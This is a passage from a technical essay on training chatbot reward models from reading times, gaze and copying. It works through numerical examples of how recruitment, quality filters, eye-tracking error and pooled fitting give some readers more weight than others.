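A reward model for chatbot answers has neither advantage. The table below shows three readers who all prefer A equally strongly, with v = 1. A developer assumes that every reader has a boundary of 1 and spends all of the recorded time deciding. Both assumptions are correct for the typical reader. The slow reader needs one extra unit of time to read the answers, and the careful reader has a boundary of 2.

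| Reader | Share of choices for A | Average recorded time | v estimated from choices alone | v estimated from choices and times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 88% | 0.76 | 1 | 1 |
| Slow | 88% | 1.76 | 1 | 0.43 |
| Careful | 98% | 1.93 | 2 | 0.5 |

For the typical reader, E[Z] and E[T] are both 0.76, so the ratio is 1, which is correct. The slow reader's ratio is 0.76/1.76, or about 0.43. The careful reader's ratio is 0.96/1.93, or about 0.5, even though this person picks A more consistently than anyone else. The slow reader's preference is estimated correctly from choices alone, so adding response times makes the estimate worse. For the careful reader, using choices alone overstates the preference, and adding response times understates it.

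Extra reading time also limits how strong a preference can appear. The average choice can't exceed 1, and the slow reader's recorded time can't fall below 1, so the estimate for this reader stays below 1. Someone who reads slowly and finds B worthless would look less decided than a typical reader with a moderate preference.

Reading could easily account for most of the time recorded for chatbot answers. An average first-language reader needs about 100 seconds to read two 200-word answers, and a competent second-language reader may need 170, while the final decision may take only a few seconds. People also start to form an opinion while they read, so it is hard to say when the decision begins. In a version of the drift-diffusion model that Krajbich and colleagues proposed in 2010, the drift depends on which option the person is looking at. Looking longer at an answer could then make the person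 more likely to choose it, whatever their reason for looking.

### A safeguard against errors in timing

In *Preference Learning with Response Time*, Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025) train reward models on the ratio of choice to time, mainly because they argue that choices reveal little about strong preferences. The choices of someone who picks A 99% of the time look almost the same as those of someone who picks it 99.9% of the time, but their response times still differ. For simple linear reward models, they prove that the error of an estimate from choices alone can grow exponentially as the rewards get larger, whereas the error of their own estimate grows far more slowly.

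Their method also did better in experiments, including one with a dataset of about 500,000 generated images. But they simulated the response times with the drift-diffusion model, so the experiments show that the method works if people decide as the model describes, but not whether they do. The method also assumes one reward function for everyone. An unknown boundary isn't a problem if everyone shares it, because it only rescales all the rewards by the same factor.

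Sawarni and colleagues note that people need time to take in the options, and that researchers often treat this delay as constant for images, although it may depend on the text when people compare language. They designed a training objective to limit the effect of timing errors. The method needs a prediction of how long people take on each pair of answers, but a small error in that prediction has almost no effect on the estimated reward. They conclude that misjudging the reading delay has only a second-order effect, which would mean that an error of 0.1 units matters about as much as an error of 0.01 normally would.

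That conclusion does not seem to hold when the delay is still in the recorded times. The safeguard compares each recorded time with the predicted one, so it can correct a wrong prediction if the recorded times are right. But an overlooked reading delay lengthens the recorded times, and a prediction learned from them includes the same delay. The comparison then can't reveal the delay, and the estimate is the same as without the safeguard, E[Z] divided by the average time including the delay. With v = 1 and b = 1, a delay of 0.1 lowers the estimate from 1 to 0.88, and a delay of 1 lowers it to 0.43.

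In another version of the method, the predicted time comes from the choices instead of the records. The delay then shows up in the comparison, but the method uses it as evidence about the preference. With a delay of 1, the estimate falls to about −0.31, so the slow reader appears to prefer B.

### Recovering an average preference from anonymous choices

Annotators often want different things, so choices alone can mislead a developer who wants to know what they prefer on average. Suppose 70% of annotators mildly prefer A (v = 0.5) and 30% strongly prefer B (v = −1.5). The average v is 0.35 − 0.45 = −0.10, which slightly favours B. But if everyone has a boundary of 1, A wins about 53% of the choices, and collecting more choices does not change that.

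Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that response times can solve this problem. Their method recovers the average preference even if every annotator is anonymous and makes only one choice, as long as they all share the same boundary. It does not require the boundary's value in advance.

The method first estimates the boundary from how often people make very quick choices. When the boundary is high, people need a lot of evidence before they decide, so very quick choices are extremely rare, even among people with strong preferences. The method then counts each choice as +1 or −1, multiplies it by a weight that depends on the response time, and averages the results. The weights fall steeply as response time increases. With b = 1, a choice made after 0.5 units of time gets a weight of about 1.01, one made after 1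 unit gets 0.16, and one made after 1.5 units gets 0.02.

In simulations, the error of the usual Bradley–Terry estimate stopped shrinking as the data grew, while the error of the new estimate kept falling. Echenique and colleagues also tested both methods on nearly 14,000 choices that 98 people had made between money now and money later. They estimated each person's preferences separately, then compared each method's estimate with the average of those preferences. On a similarity scale where 1 is a perfect match, their method reached about 0.998 with 5,000 choices. The Bradley–Terry estimate levelled off at 0.993 to 0.994, which left little room for improvement.

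Neither test involved reading long texts, so two of the paper's appendices are more relevant to chatbot answers. The first covers the time people spend taking in the options. If this delay is the same for every choice, the method can estimate it from the quickest responses and subtract it. Without this step, the boundary estimate would grow without limit as data accumulated. If the delay varies, the method would have to estimate a person's delay and preference together, possibly from a single choice, and the researchers leave that problem open.

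They suggest handling long chatbot answers by adding the effect of length to the preference side of the model. This could work if length makes people more or less likely to prefer an answer. But slow reading delays a choice without favouring either answer, so the extra term seems unlikely to remove the delay.

A delay that varies between readers could change the result a lot in the example with the 70% and the 30%. Suppose the people who strongly prefer B are also slow readers who need one extra unit of time. The quickest choices all come from the other group, so the method still estimates the boundary correctly but estimates the delay as zero. The slow readers' choices then get almost no weight. The estimated average moves from −0.10 to about +0.34, which makes A look clearly better. An estimate from choices alone would be about +0.05, so using response times makes the result less accurate.

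The second appendix covers the case where people have different boundaries. Echenique and colleagues acknowledge that such differences are "not harmless". With one choice from each person, the method cannot estimate every boundary, and its estimate settles on the lowest one in the population. If half the annotators have a boundary of 1 and the other half a boundary of 2, it treats everyone as having a boundary of 1. A careful annotator with v = 1 then contributes only about 0.14 to the average instead of 1, because careful people seldom choose quickly.

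Their result still holds approximately if the boundaries are close together, and a developer who knows which group each annotator belongs to can estimate a boundary for each group. But the appendix on boundaries leaves out reading time, and the one on reading time assumes a common boundary, so neither covers annotators who differ in both. An ordinary example would be a second-language reader who reads slowly and double-checks before choosing.

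### What behaviour alone cannot reveal

All these methods need an assumption about how preferences turn into behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that some such assumption is unavoidable. They describe a person as a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns those wants into actions and includes all the person's habits, mistakes and biases. Their first theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function.

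The proof takes one line, because a planner that ignores the reward can produce the observed behaviour whatever the person wants. More data of the same kind cannot help, because the theorem holds even when the observer knows exactly how the person behaves in every situation.

The simple model of reading time contains the product c × liking, which stays the same if both numbers change sign. So a reader who lingers on answers they like produces the same reading times as a reader with the opposite tastes who lingers on answers they dislike. A third reader might have no preferences and produce the same times by coincidence.

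Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation that fits doesn't work either. Reversing both the reward and the planner takes only two minus signs, so the reversed explanation is about as simple as the original. That alone is enough to make reading times ambiguous. Some absurd explanations, such as that the person wants nothing and acts by fixed rules, are among the simplest. They also argue, though only as a conjecture, that any sensible account of human preferences is more complicated than these.

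Learning preferences from behaviour may still be possible despite the theorem. People constantly infer what others want, and they often reach the same conclusions. Armstrong and Mindermann attribute this to shared assumptions about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour. A reward model could use such assumptions too, although it cannot learn them from the behaviour itself.

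*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) tests how few assumptions are enough. It first assumes that a person has the same biases across several tasks, which rules out some explanations but not the reversed one. The reversed explanation becomes implausible if we also assume that people come fairly close to getting what they want, and the theorem then no longer obviously applies to the resulting method. However, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) cites experiments from 2019 that learned the model of behaviour and the reward in two separate steps and met significant practical difficulties.

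Another kind of data can help, though it usually requires its own assumptions. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) studies models that must infer a new person's preferences from a few examples in the prompt. It proves that these models cannot always do so from choices alone, but can if they also have response times. However, the proof sets the boundaries at −1/2 and 1/2 for everyone, so it assumes that all people are equally cautious.

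The most direct addition to reading time would be some explicit ratings from each reader. If a person gives higher ratings to the answers they spend longer on, the developer can rule out the reversed explanation for that person. Readers whose times vary more need to give more ratings. The two readers from the discussion of ADHD both average 10 seconds longer on answers they like, but their times have standard deviations of 5 and 20 seconds. For the difference to be twice its standard error, with difficulty held constant, the steadier reader has to rate two liked and two disliked answers, and the more variable reader 32 of each. Google's developers rated their coding assistant on 0.6% of turns. At that rate, four ratings would take nearly 700 turns and 64 would take more than 10,000.

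## Whose reading is recorded, filtered out or simulated

Ratings can help a developer interpret someone's reading only if that person is in the data. OASST-ETC, GREAT and IFLLM, the datasets that combine gaze with opinions of chatbot answers, leave out many of the readers whose behaviour differs most from the average, because recruitment excludes some and quality checks remove others. Synthetic gaze needs no new recordings, but the models that predict it were also trained on data from small groups of readers.

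### Who takes part

| Dataset | Readers | Who they were | What the researchers removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST-ETC | 24 | People with at least a master's degree from an institution that taught in English, average age 32 | 2 of 26 people |
| GREAT | 38 | University students taught in English, average age 21, none strictly a native speaker | 83 of 570 readings of answer pairs |
| IFLLM | 59 | Experienced crowdworkers | 24 of 83 people, with 9.4% of the tasks |

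Lopez-Cardona and colleagues required strong English for OASST-ETC so that participants would understand the task and judge the answers well. None of the 24 participants reported a neurological or psychiatric history or any medication, so the dataset probably contains nobody with diagnosed ADHD or autism. Participants could skip up to 15 of their 45 prompts if they knew too little about the subject. They were highly educated and read about fairly familiar subjects, whereas people often ask chatbots about things they don't understand.

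Samples this small can miss whole groups even with random recruitment. If 5 to 10% of people have dyslexia, the chance that a random sample of 24 includes none of them is between 8 and 29%. A typical sample would include one or two, far too few to check whether a reward model works for them.

About a third of GREAT's readers reported English equivalent to 5.5 or lower on IELTS, a test scored from 0 to 9, and 5% reported 8 or above. He and colleagues could therefore compare their reward model's accuracy for stronger and weaker readers of English, although with 38 people they could detect only a large difference. They have no native speakers for comparison.

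For IFLLM, Chang and colleagues at first accepted only "master" workers, crowdworkers whom Amazon recognises for their strong records. To get a wider range of people, they later admitted anyone with at least 10,000 approved tasks and an acceptance rate of 97%. Even this rule probably favours fast readers. At three minutes a task, 10,000 tasks take 500 hours. Adults with dyslexia take 50% longer to read on average, and someone who took that much longer over each task would need 750 hours to earn the same pay. In addition, 27 of the 83 workers did 80% of the tasks. On average, each of them did about eight times as many as each of the other 56, so the data mostly reflect their habits.

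### Checks for careless reading

Researchers need a way to remove careless work, especially when they pay by the task. Suppose attentive readers prefer answer A 73% of the time, which corresponds to a score difference of 1. If people who choose at random make 30% of the comparisons, A's share falls to 66% and the estimated difference to 0.67.

The harm careless workers do depends on how many tasks they complete. Chang and colleagues removed 29% of their workers, but those workers had done only 9.4% of the tasks. Even if they had always chosen at random, keeping them would have reduced a score difference of 1 only to about 0.89. Their gaze and mouse data might have done more damage, since someone who leaves an answer open while doing something else appears to be reading it for a long time.

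GREAT's main check on reading time is badly suited to catching carelessness. It removed readings that were more than two standard deviations longer or shorter than the average. In the cleaned data, the average reading took 21.4 seconds, with a standard deviation of 9.4 seconds. That would put the upper cutoff at about 40 seconds, or 98 words a minute for a text of average length (65 words). The actual cutoff was probably somewhat higher, because the researchers set it before removing the slowest readings. But a student who reads at 61 words a minute, like the weaker Japanese readers of English, would need 64 seconds and could easily be excluded. The lower cutoff is about 3 seconds, so someone who only glanced at the text for 5 seconds would pass.

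The rule can also change the make-up of a dataset. Suppose 90% of readings come from people who average 20 seconds, with a standard deviation of 6, and 10% from slower readers who average 32 seconds, with a standard deviation of 9. If reading times in both groups follow a bell curve, the rule removes about 2% of the first group's readings and 34% of the second's. The slower group's share of the data falls from 10% to 7%, and the readings that remain are mostly its faster ones. Comparing each reading with the same person's other readings would still catch interruptions without removing so many readings from people who always read slowly, but it would miss people who read carelessly throughout.

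He and colleagues also removed readings without enough valid gaze data and cases where participants did not rate a pair within the 30-second limit. Most took far less time, but the limit could still exclude someone who likes to reread both answers before deciding.

IFLLM's checks concern how much people read instead of how fast. Chang and colleagues flagged 39 of the 83 workers because less than 75% of their gaze data fell inside the answer boxes or because they got through less than 30% of an answer on average. The researchers then read the workers' summaries of their conversations and removed 24 people whose summaries were weak or non-committal.

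Since nearly half of these experienced workers failed at least one of the two rules, the rules probably pick up ordinary habits as well as carelessness. Chang and colleagues sorted the gaze recordings into types and found that some people read steadily to the end, some read up to a point and then went back, and some barely read the answer at all. A person who finds what they need in the first sentence has a good reason to stop there. The 75% rule also seems to count time spent typing questions and filling in the form, which would disadvantage slow typists.

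Reading the summaries probably kept in some workers whom the automatic rules would have removed, but it also tested their writing. Someone who struggles to write English may produce a weak summary of a conversation they understood. The website asked workers about their background and education, so the researchers could check whether the people they removed differed from the rest.

### Errors in tracking the eyes

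Software that estimates gaze from ordinary camera images works better for some people than for others. In *Investigating Bias and Fairness in Appearance-based Gaze Estimation*, Akgül, Şahin and Kalkan (2026) tested leading models of this kind and found significant differences in performance by ethnicity and gender. Existing methods for reducing bias helped only a little. These results may not apply directly to WebGazer, the software behind IFLLM, because it learns from each user's eyes during calibration.

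To calibrate WebGazer, a worker clicks several times on each of eight buttons around the screen, and the software assumes that the worker is looking at the button during every click. A worker who looks away while clicking therefore gives the software the wrong positions. Reflections on glasses, drooping eyelids and dim light could plausibly cause errors too, since they hide part of the eye from the camera. The worker then looks at the centre of the screen, and can start a task only if the measured accuracy is at least 70%. Chang and colleagues chose this threshold as a compromise between the quality and the amount of data, because workers had different cameras. Anyone who never reached it is presumably not among the 83.

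Among those who pass, poor tracking makes preferences look weaker. Suppose two people each spend 40 seconds on the answer they prefer and 30 on the other. If the software assigns 5% of the first person's time on each answer to the other answer, it records 39.5 and 30.5 seconds, a gap of 9 seconds. If the error is 25% for the second person, it records 37.5 and 32.5 seconds, a gap of 5. A system that treats the gap as strength of preference would give the second person's opinion little more than half the weight of the first's.

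Head movement adds to the error. For good accuracy, WebGazer users have to keep their heads inside a green box on the screen, which is harder for people with tremors or tics. Chang and colleagues computed the share of time the head was in the box as one of their features. A reward model could use it to rely less on gaze when tracking was poor.

Dedicated eye trackers are more accurate, but they can also lead researchers to exclude people. For OASST-ETC, participants looked at a cross before each answer so that the researchers could correct any shift in the recorded position. If the gaze still lay too far from the words, the researchers discarded that answer. They discarded five of the roughly 60 answers that one person read and two of the roughly 60 that another read, then replaced both people because they wanted complete data. In GREAT, participants had to keep still, and the researchers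 checked each calibration on the screen but did not record its quality, so nobody can use those checks to find out whether tracking was worse for some participants.

Corrections can also erase real eye movements. Recorded gaze often drifts up or down, so a fixation appears to be on the wrong line. When a fixation in OASST-ETC landed on a different line and further to the right than the one before, the researchers assumed this was drift and moved it back to the previous line. That assumption is reasonable for most readers, but in the study by Franzen and colleagues, adults with dyslexia made twice as many stray movements up or down the page as other adults. The correction would make some of those movements look like normal reading along a line.

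Mouse data avoids many of these problems, but IFLLM may make mouse movements look more informative than they usually are. Mouse and gaze positions were positively correlated for nearly every worker, but the instructions encouraged workers to move the mouse to wherever they were looking, and people using an ordinary chatbot get no such instruction.

### Averaging over readers

Lopez-Cardona and colleagues averaged the eye-movement measures of people who had read the same answer in OASST-ETC, to reduce individual differences. But at most three people read each answer, so one unusual reader can change the result. Suppose two people spend 0.30 seconds per word on answer A and 0.33 on answer B, while a slower third person spends 0.70 on A and 0.55 on B. Two of the three spend longer on B, but the average is higher for A (0.43 seconds, compared with 0.40 for B).

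Across the dataset's eight groups of three readers, average reading time per word ranged from 0.46 to 0.65 seconds, although some of this variation may come from the texts, since each group read different ones. Averaging can also hide differences of opinion. All three readers in a group agreed on only 107 of 326 pairs of answers. For the rest, at least one reader disagreed or had skipped the prompt.

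### The readers behind synthetic gaze

GazeReward removes differences between readers more fully than averaging does. It uses synthetic gaze, and its predictors give the same reading times for a text whoever the user is. This prevents slow readers' times from getting extra weight, since users' times aren't recorded. But it means the reward model relies on the reading patterns of the people whose data trained the predictors, as if everyone read the way they do.

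Lopez-Cardona and colleagues list the collections of recordings that trained the two predictors, one for total reading time alone and one for five measures.

| Collection | Readers | Sentences | Predictor trained on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dundee | 20 | 2,367 | Reading time only |
| GECO | 23 | 2,449 | Reading time only |
| ZuCo 1 | 12 | 300 | Both |
| ZuCo 2 | 18 | 349 | Both |
| Provo | 84 | 189 | Five measures |

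By these counts, the first predictor learned from 73 people and the second from 114. In the first predictor's collections, 88% of the sentences come from Dundee and GECO, which have only 43 readers between them. The list does not give the readers' ages, first languages or reading skills. GECO's full title describes it as a corpus of monolingual and bilingual reading, so the first predictor may have learned from some second-language readers.

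If these groups were random samples of the population, the first would include about four to seven people with dyslexia. Their reading would have little effect on the predictions, which follow the average. The developers of this predictor also divided each fixation time by the average for its collection before combining the data. This prevents a slow group from distorting the combined times, but the predictor also cannot learn how much slower that group was.

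GazeReward's reward model also excluded people's judgements of answers in languages other than English. OASST1, one of its two preference datasets, contains messages in 35 languages from a project with more than 13,500 volunteers. The researchers used only the English messages because the predictors were trained only on English texts.

### Which readers language models predict best

Reward models can also favour some readers through estimates of how predictable a text is. The reward model for GREAT, for example, uses surprisal estimates from Llama 7B.

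Haller, Bolliger and Jäger (2024), in *Language models emulate certain cognitive profiles*, examined whose reading times surprisal predicts best. They used recordings of 61 native German speakers who had taken 13 tests of abilities such as vocabulary, working memory and reading fluency. For each test, they split the readers into higher- and lower-scoring halves. Using each of five language models, they then measured how much surprisal improved predictions of reading time in each half, beyond what word length and frequency already explained.

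With all five models, surprisal improved predictions more for readers with smaller vocabularies and for those who scored lower on one test of working memory. Haller and colleagues conclude that the models resemble readers with lower verbal intelligence. The evidence is stronger for vocabulary than for verbal reasoning. On a test in which people answered questions and completed sentences, the difference was significant with only two of the five models.

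The result may seem odd, since language models are trained on far more text than any person reads. The researchers explain that a model still assigns higher probability to common wording than to rare wording, whereas people with large vocabularies have little trouble with either. A simpler explanation could account for part of the result. Readers who scored higher on most of the tests slowed down less at surprising words, so surprisal would predict their reading times less well even if the model's predictions matched their own.

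The pattern also depends on the measure. Haller and colleagues tested entropy, the model's uncertainty about the next word before it appears. With all five models, entropy improved predictions more for people who scored higher on two tests of working memory, including the one on which surprisal had improved predictions more for the lower-scoring half. A language model's measures therefore don't simply fit one kind of reader best. Many participants had an academic background, so the lower-scoring half may tell us little about adults with low literacy.

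The study did not test reward models. If its surprisal results carry over, a reward model that uses surprisal as a stand-in for reading effort would describe people with large vocabularies less accurately. This bias would be opposite to that of recruitment, which favours highly educated people.

### Is gaze free of human bias?

Lopez-Cardona and colleagues write in the GazeReward paper that eye-tracking, unlike questionnaires or annotation, "does not suffer from human biases". This is partly reasonable. People don't consciously choose most of their fixations, so politeness probably affects gaze less than it affects ratings. Gaze also doesn't depend on what someone thinks a score of 4 out of 5 means. The OASST-ETC paper, by most of the same researchers, is more cautious and describes eye-tracking as more robust against cognitive biases.

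But gaze has its own biases, some unrelated to the answer. In IFLLM, which words workers looked at depended partly on where the answer appeared on the page. They looked mostly at the opening words of the right-hand answer, but concentrated on the area just below the top of the left-hand one. A reader's first language, reading skill and age also affect gaze, as does tracking quality.

GazeReward still learns from explicit preferences, so any bias in those judgements remains in the labels. The paper's impact statement is more accurate when it warns that human feedback and gaze predictors "inevitably reflect aspects of their training data".

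## How pooling gives some readers more weight

Most developers pool their data, fitting one reward model to everyone's records as if they all came from one person. *PEBS* points out that such a model describes an average rater who may not resemble anyone. Readers whose behaviour produces more records, or more consistent ones, influence that average more than others who care just as much.

Suppose there are two equally large groups of readers. Everyone in group A prefers answer 1 to answer 2 by one unit, the difference at which the Bradley–Terry formula gives a 73% chance of choosing the preferred answer. Everyone in group B prefers answer 2 by the same amount. If both groups followed the formula, group A would pick answer 1 in 73% of comparisons and group B in 27%. The pooled choices would split evenly and the reward model would give both answers the same score, which is right because the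 groups' preferences cancel out. Differences in behaviour can break the tie in three ways, even though nobody's preferences change.

### More records

Suppose a system learns only from copying. Group A prefers answer 1 and its members copy it 40% of the time, while group B prefers answer 2 and its members copy it 10% of the time. Nobody copies the answer they like less. With 100 readers in each group, the system records 40 copies of answer 1 and 10 of answer 2. If the developer treats each copy as a vote, answer 1 gets 80% of the votes. The answers would tie only if B outnumbered A by four to one, so answer 1 wins whenever A makes up more than 20% of readers.

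Wang and colleagues designed their method for training on copies to address this problem. In their model, a user copies an answer only if they like it and also act on it. They note that people often copy good answers to factual questions but rarely copy from open-ended conversation, even when they are satisfied. However, their method estimates users' propensity to copy when satisfied from only the question and answer, so two groups that react differently to the same text get the same estimate. They also simulated the copies from datasets of explicit ratings, so their results don't show how much this propensity varies among real people.

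Readers who use a system heavily get more weight, just as readers who copy often do. A minority of workers did most of IFLLM's tasks, so they also had most of the influence on its reward model.

### Sharper signals

One group can also have more influence when both supply the same number of records. Researchers describe this with a number β, the signal sharpness, which measures how reliably a person's recorded behaviour follows their preference. In the version that Liu and colleagues give, the probability that a record favours answer 1 is

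σ(β × (u₁ − u₂))

where u₁ and u₂ are how much the person likes each answer. With β = 1 this is the Bradley–Terry formula. With β = 0 the record is a coin toss, and with a large β it almost always matches the preference. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives a sense of the scale. Halving β has the same effect as halving every difference in preference, so someone whose records were right 90% of the time would be right only 75% of the time.

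Liu and colleagues describe β as a measure of an annotator's reliability or expertise. When β is estimated from reading behaviour, it can be low for reasons unrelated to judgement, such as poor eye tracking or reading times that vary a lot. Of the two readers in the discussion of ADHD, one spent longer on the answer they preferred 92% of the time, and the other 64% of the time. If each preferred that answer by one unit, their β values would be about 2.4 and 0.6.

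Suppose β is 2 for group A and 0.5 for group B. The records then favour answer 1 in these shares:

- group A: σ(2) = 88%
- group B: σ(−0.5) = 38%
- both groups pooled: 0.5 × 88% + 0.5 × 38% = 63%

A reward model fitted to this data scores answer 1 about 0.53 higher, although the true average difference is zero. Collecting more data does not correct this error. With 1,000 records, the 63% has a standard error of only about 1.5 percentage points, so the developer would see a clear preference that does not exist.

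To find how large A must be for its preference to prevail, let a be A's share of the readers and set the pooled share to one half:

0.881a + 0.378(1 − a) = 0.5

This gives a = 0.122 / 0.503, or about 24%. A's preference prevails whenever A exceeds that share, even if B outnumbers it three to one. A's records average 0.38 above one half and B's only 0.12 below it, so one member of A offsets about three members of B.

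Answer 1 can still win even if B cares more than A. If B's members preferred answer 2 by three units, answer 2 would be better on average by one unit, but answer 1 would still win 53% of the records. B would have to care four times as much as A to produce a tie. We can't detect this from the pooled data, because choices depend only on sharpness multiplied by preference, just as they depend on caution multiplied by preference in the drift-diffusion model.

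Extra sharpness matters less once signals are fairly sharp. If A's records matched its preference every time, the threshold would fall only from 24% to about 20%. Very sharp signals also have a drawback, which Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) point out in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*. Such signals show the order of a person's preferences but not their strength, because someone who always picks their favourite makes the same choice whether they like it slightly better or much better.

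If the groups agreed, unequal sharpness would not change the ranking, as long as both β values were positive.

### Why estimating each person's sharpness can make things worse

An obvious response is to estimate β for each annotator and include it in the model. *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) describes several methods that do this, including CrowdBT, which gives less weight to inconsistent annotators. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) suggests multiplying each annotator's contribution to training by a reliability score. Both approaches make sense if everyone wants the same thing and inconsistency is just error. The formula with β makes the same assumption, since it is usually used with a single reward function for everyone.

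When the groups disagree, including β increases A's advantage. Suppose the developer knows that β is 2 for A and 0.5 for B. In the fitting, each record then counts in proportion to its β, so A's records count four times as heavily as B's. The tie now occurs when

2 × 0.381 × a = 0.5 × 0.122 × (1 − a)

which gives a share of about 7%. A's preference would prevail even if B outnumbered it by twelve to one. The developer would have measured both groups' sharpness correctly and still made the result less fair than a model that ignored it.

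If the developer has to estimate β from the same records, B may lose all influence. With a single reward function, the best fit to the example scores answer 1 higher and gives B a β of zero. If β can be negative, the best fit gives B a β of −0.5, which treats B's choices as the reverse of its preferences.

*Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that allows such negative values, so it can use feedback from people who consistently give wrong answers. It compares each person's choices with the ranking learned so far and reverses the choices of those who consistently oppose that ranking. The method needs reliable people to outnumber adversarial ones. When they did, it found the right direction in about 99% of synthetic tests, and it also worked well on simulated robot-control tasks. Those tasks, however, had a correct reward to recover. If applied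 to readers with different tastes, the method could mistake an honest minority for adversaries and count its preferences in reverse. Hosseini and colleagues did not test the method on language models, so this risk is an inference from how it works.

### Reversed signals

Some readers may have a negative β. If members of B spend longest on answers they find difficult, and the system counts long reading as liking, their records will tend to favour the answer they dislike. With β = −0.5, B's records favour answer 1 in σ(0.5) = 62% of cases. Pooling them with A's records, which favour answer 1 in 88% of cases, gives a share of 75%.

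Recruiting more members of B would not correct this ranking, because every new record adds evidence for the answer they dislike. Even if all the readers belonged to B, and so preferred answer 2, the reward model would still score answer 1 higher.

A method that reverses negative signals would help here, but it can't identify when to reverse them, because a reader with the opposite tastes and a β of 0.5 would produce the same records.

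The table compares the three cases with the one in which both groups behave alike.

| Case | Records favouring answer 1 | Score difference | Share of readers above which A prevails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same behaviour in both groups | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| A copies four times as often | 80% | 1.39 | 20% |
| A's signals are sharper (β = 2 and 0.5) | 63% | 0.53 | 24% |
| B's signals are reversed (β = 2 and −0.5) | 75% | 1.11 | None, since answer 1 wins even without A |

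The values of β and the copying rates are invented. Reading research makes such differences plausible, but nobody appears to have estimated β for groups of readers.

### What a pooled score measures

Real reward models compare many answers, not just two. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that, in that case, a pooled Bradley–Terry model ranks answers by their Borda count and not by how much people like them on average.

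The Borda count is a voting rule in which each voter ranks the candidates, and a candidate gets one point for every rival ranked below them. For a reward model, an answer's Borda count is the average probability that people choose it over the other answers.

Suppose 60% of readers rank three answers in the order 1, 2, 3, and the other 40% rank them 2, 3, 1. If everyone always chooses accordingly, the Borda counts are:

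- Answer 1 beats answer 2 in 60% of comparisons and answer 3 in 60%, an average of 60%.
- Answer 2 beats answer 1 in 40% and answer 3 in 100%, an average of 70%.
- Answer 3 beats answer 1 in 40% and answer 2 in 0%, an average of 20%.

The reward model scores answer 2 highest, although most readers prefer answer 1. That may be acceptable, since answer 2 is nobody's last choice. But answer 1 would score highest if answer 3 weren't in the data, so an answer's rank depends partly on which other answers the developer included.

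The rule also gives too little weight to strong preferences. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose the information is a slight nuisance to 80% of users (−1) and very useful to the other 20% (+10). Including it is better by 1.2 on average, but users prefer the answer without it in 80% of comparisons, so the reward model learns to leave it out.

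Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover how options rank by average liking from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) notes that developers can't sort users into groups and fit a reward for each group if each user gives only one comparison and the data don't show who they are.

Signal sharpness also affects the Borda count. A reader with a β near zero chooses each answer about half the time, which raises all the counts equally and barely affects the ranking. A reader with a negative β in effect votes for the reverse of their own ranking.

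Some variation is harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that the reward model still ranks answers by average liking if the hidden influences add the same kind of random variation to every answer independently. Interruptions while reading may roughly meet this condition, but the extra time that second-language readers spend on rare words does not, because it depends on the answer.

Disagreement between readers can also make the pooled data inconsistent. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, give an example in which two thirds of the pooled choices favour answer 1 over answer 2, two thirds favour 2 over 3, and two thirds favour 3 over 1. No set of scores can fit all three results, because answer 1 would have to score higher than itself. A more detailed representation of the answers may make the problem worse, because a model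 that distinguishes more answers may be exposed to more such cycles.

### From a small score difference to a different chatbot

Training can turn a modest difference in scores into a large difference in what a chatbot writes. In the standard form of RLHF that Liu and colleagues describe, the ideal result of training is

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(score / τ)

where τ sets the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model. Suppose the original model is equally likely to write either answer, and the score difference is the 0.53 from the example with sharper signals. With τ = 1, the trained model writes answer 1 in 63% of cases. With τ = 0.1, a weaker penalty, it does so in 99.5% of cases. Preferences that were evenly split have then produced a chatbot that almost never writes what half its readers want. If the scores had been equal, training would have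 left the two answers at 50% each, whatever the value of τ.

Without a penalty, the trained model always gives the answer with the highest score. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) calls this preference collapse and cites earlier work in which it disproportionately affected groups underrepresented in the data.

The penalty does not guarantee fairness either. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) shows that the trained model inherits the original model's imbalances because the penalty keeps it close to that model. Suppose the original model uses plain wording in 5% of its answers, and the reward model has correctly learned that readers prefer plain wording in 63% of comparisons. With τ = 1, training raises that 5% share only to about 8%. Correcting the reward model may therefore not be enough for readers whose preferred style was rare in the original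 model's answers.

These results describe ideal training, which real training only approximates. But Meta's chatbot provides direct evidence for the general pattern, because it said goodbye more often when Meta trained it on users' heart reactions.

If some readers' signals are clearer than others', the same process should move answers towards the length, vocabulary and layout that suit those readers. People disagree about these features. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied two datasets in which several annotators had compared the same answers. Annotators disagreed on about 39% of the pairs in one and 24% in the other, excluding cases with only ties or slight preferences. In samples of the disagreements, length played a part in 38% and 44% of them, format in 20% and 32%, and complexity in 10% in both datasets.

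Ordinary reward models' scores largely failed to reflect these disagreements. One model, trained on combined scores, put the two answers 1.57 points apart on average when annotators agreed and 1.22 points apart when they disagreed. Training on each annotator's judgement separately did not solve the problem. Training a chatbot with such a model rewards it for picking a side on a divisive question of style almost as much as on a question where everyone agrees.

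We lack evidence that these disagreements follow differences in reading. Second-language readers may want shorter or plainer answers than first-language readers, but Zhang and colleagues did not compare these groups. If style preferences are unrelated to how sharp a reader's signal is, the readers with the sharpest signals want the same mix of styles as everyone else, and pooling does not favour any style.

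### Could the skew feed on itself?

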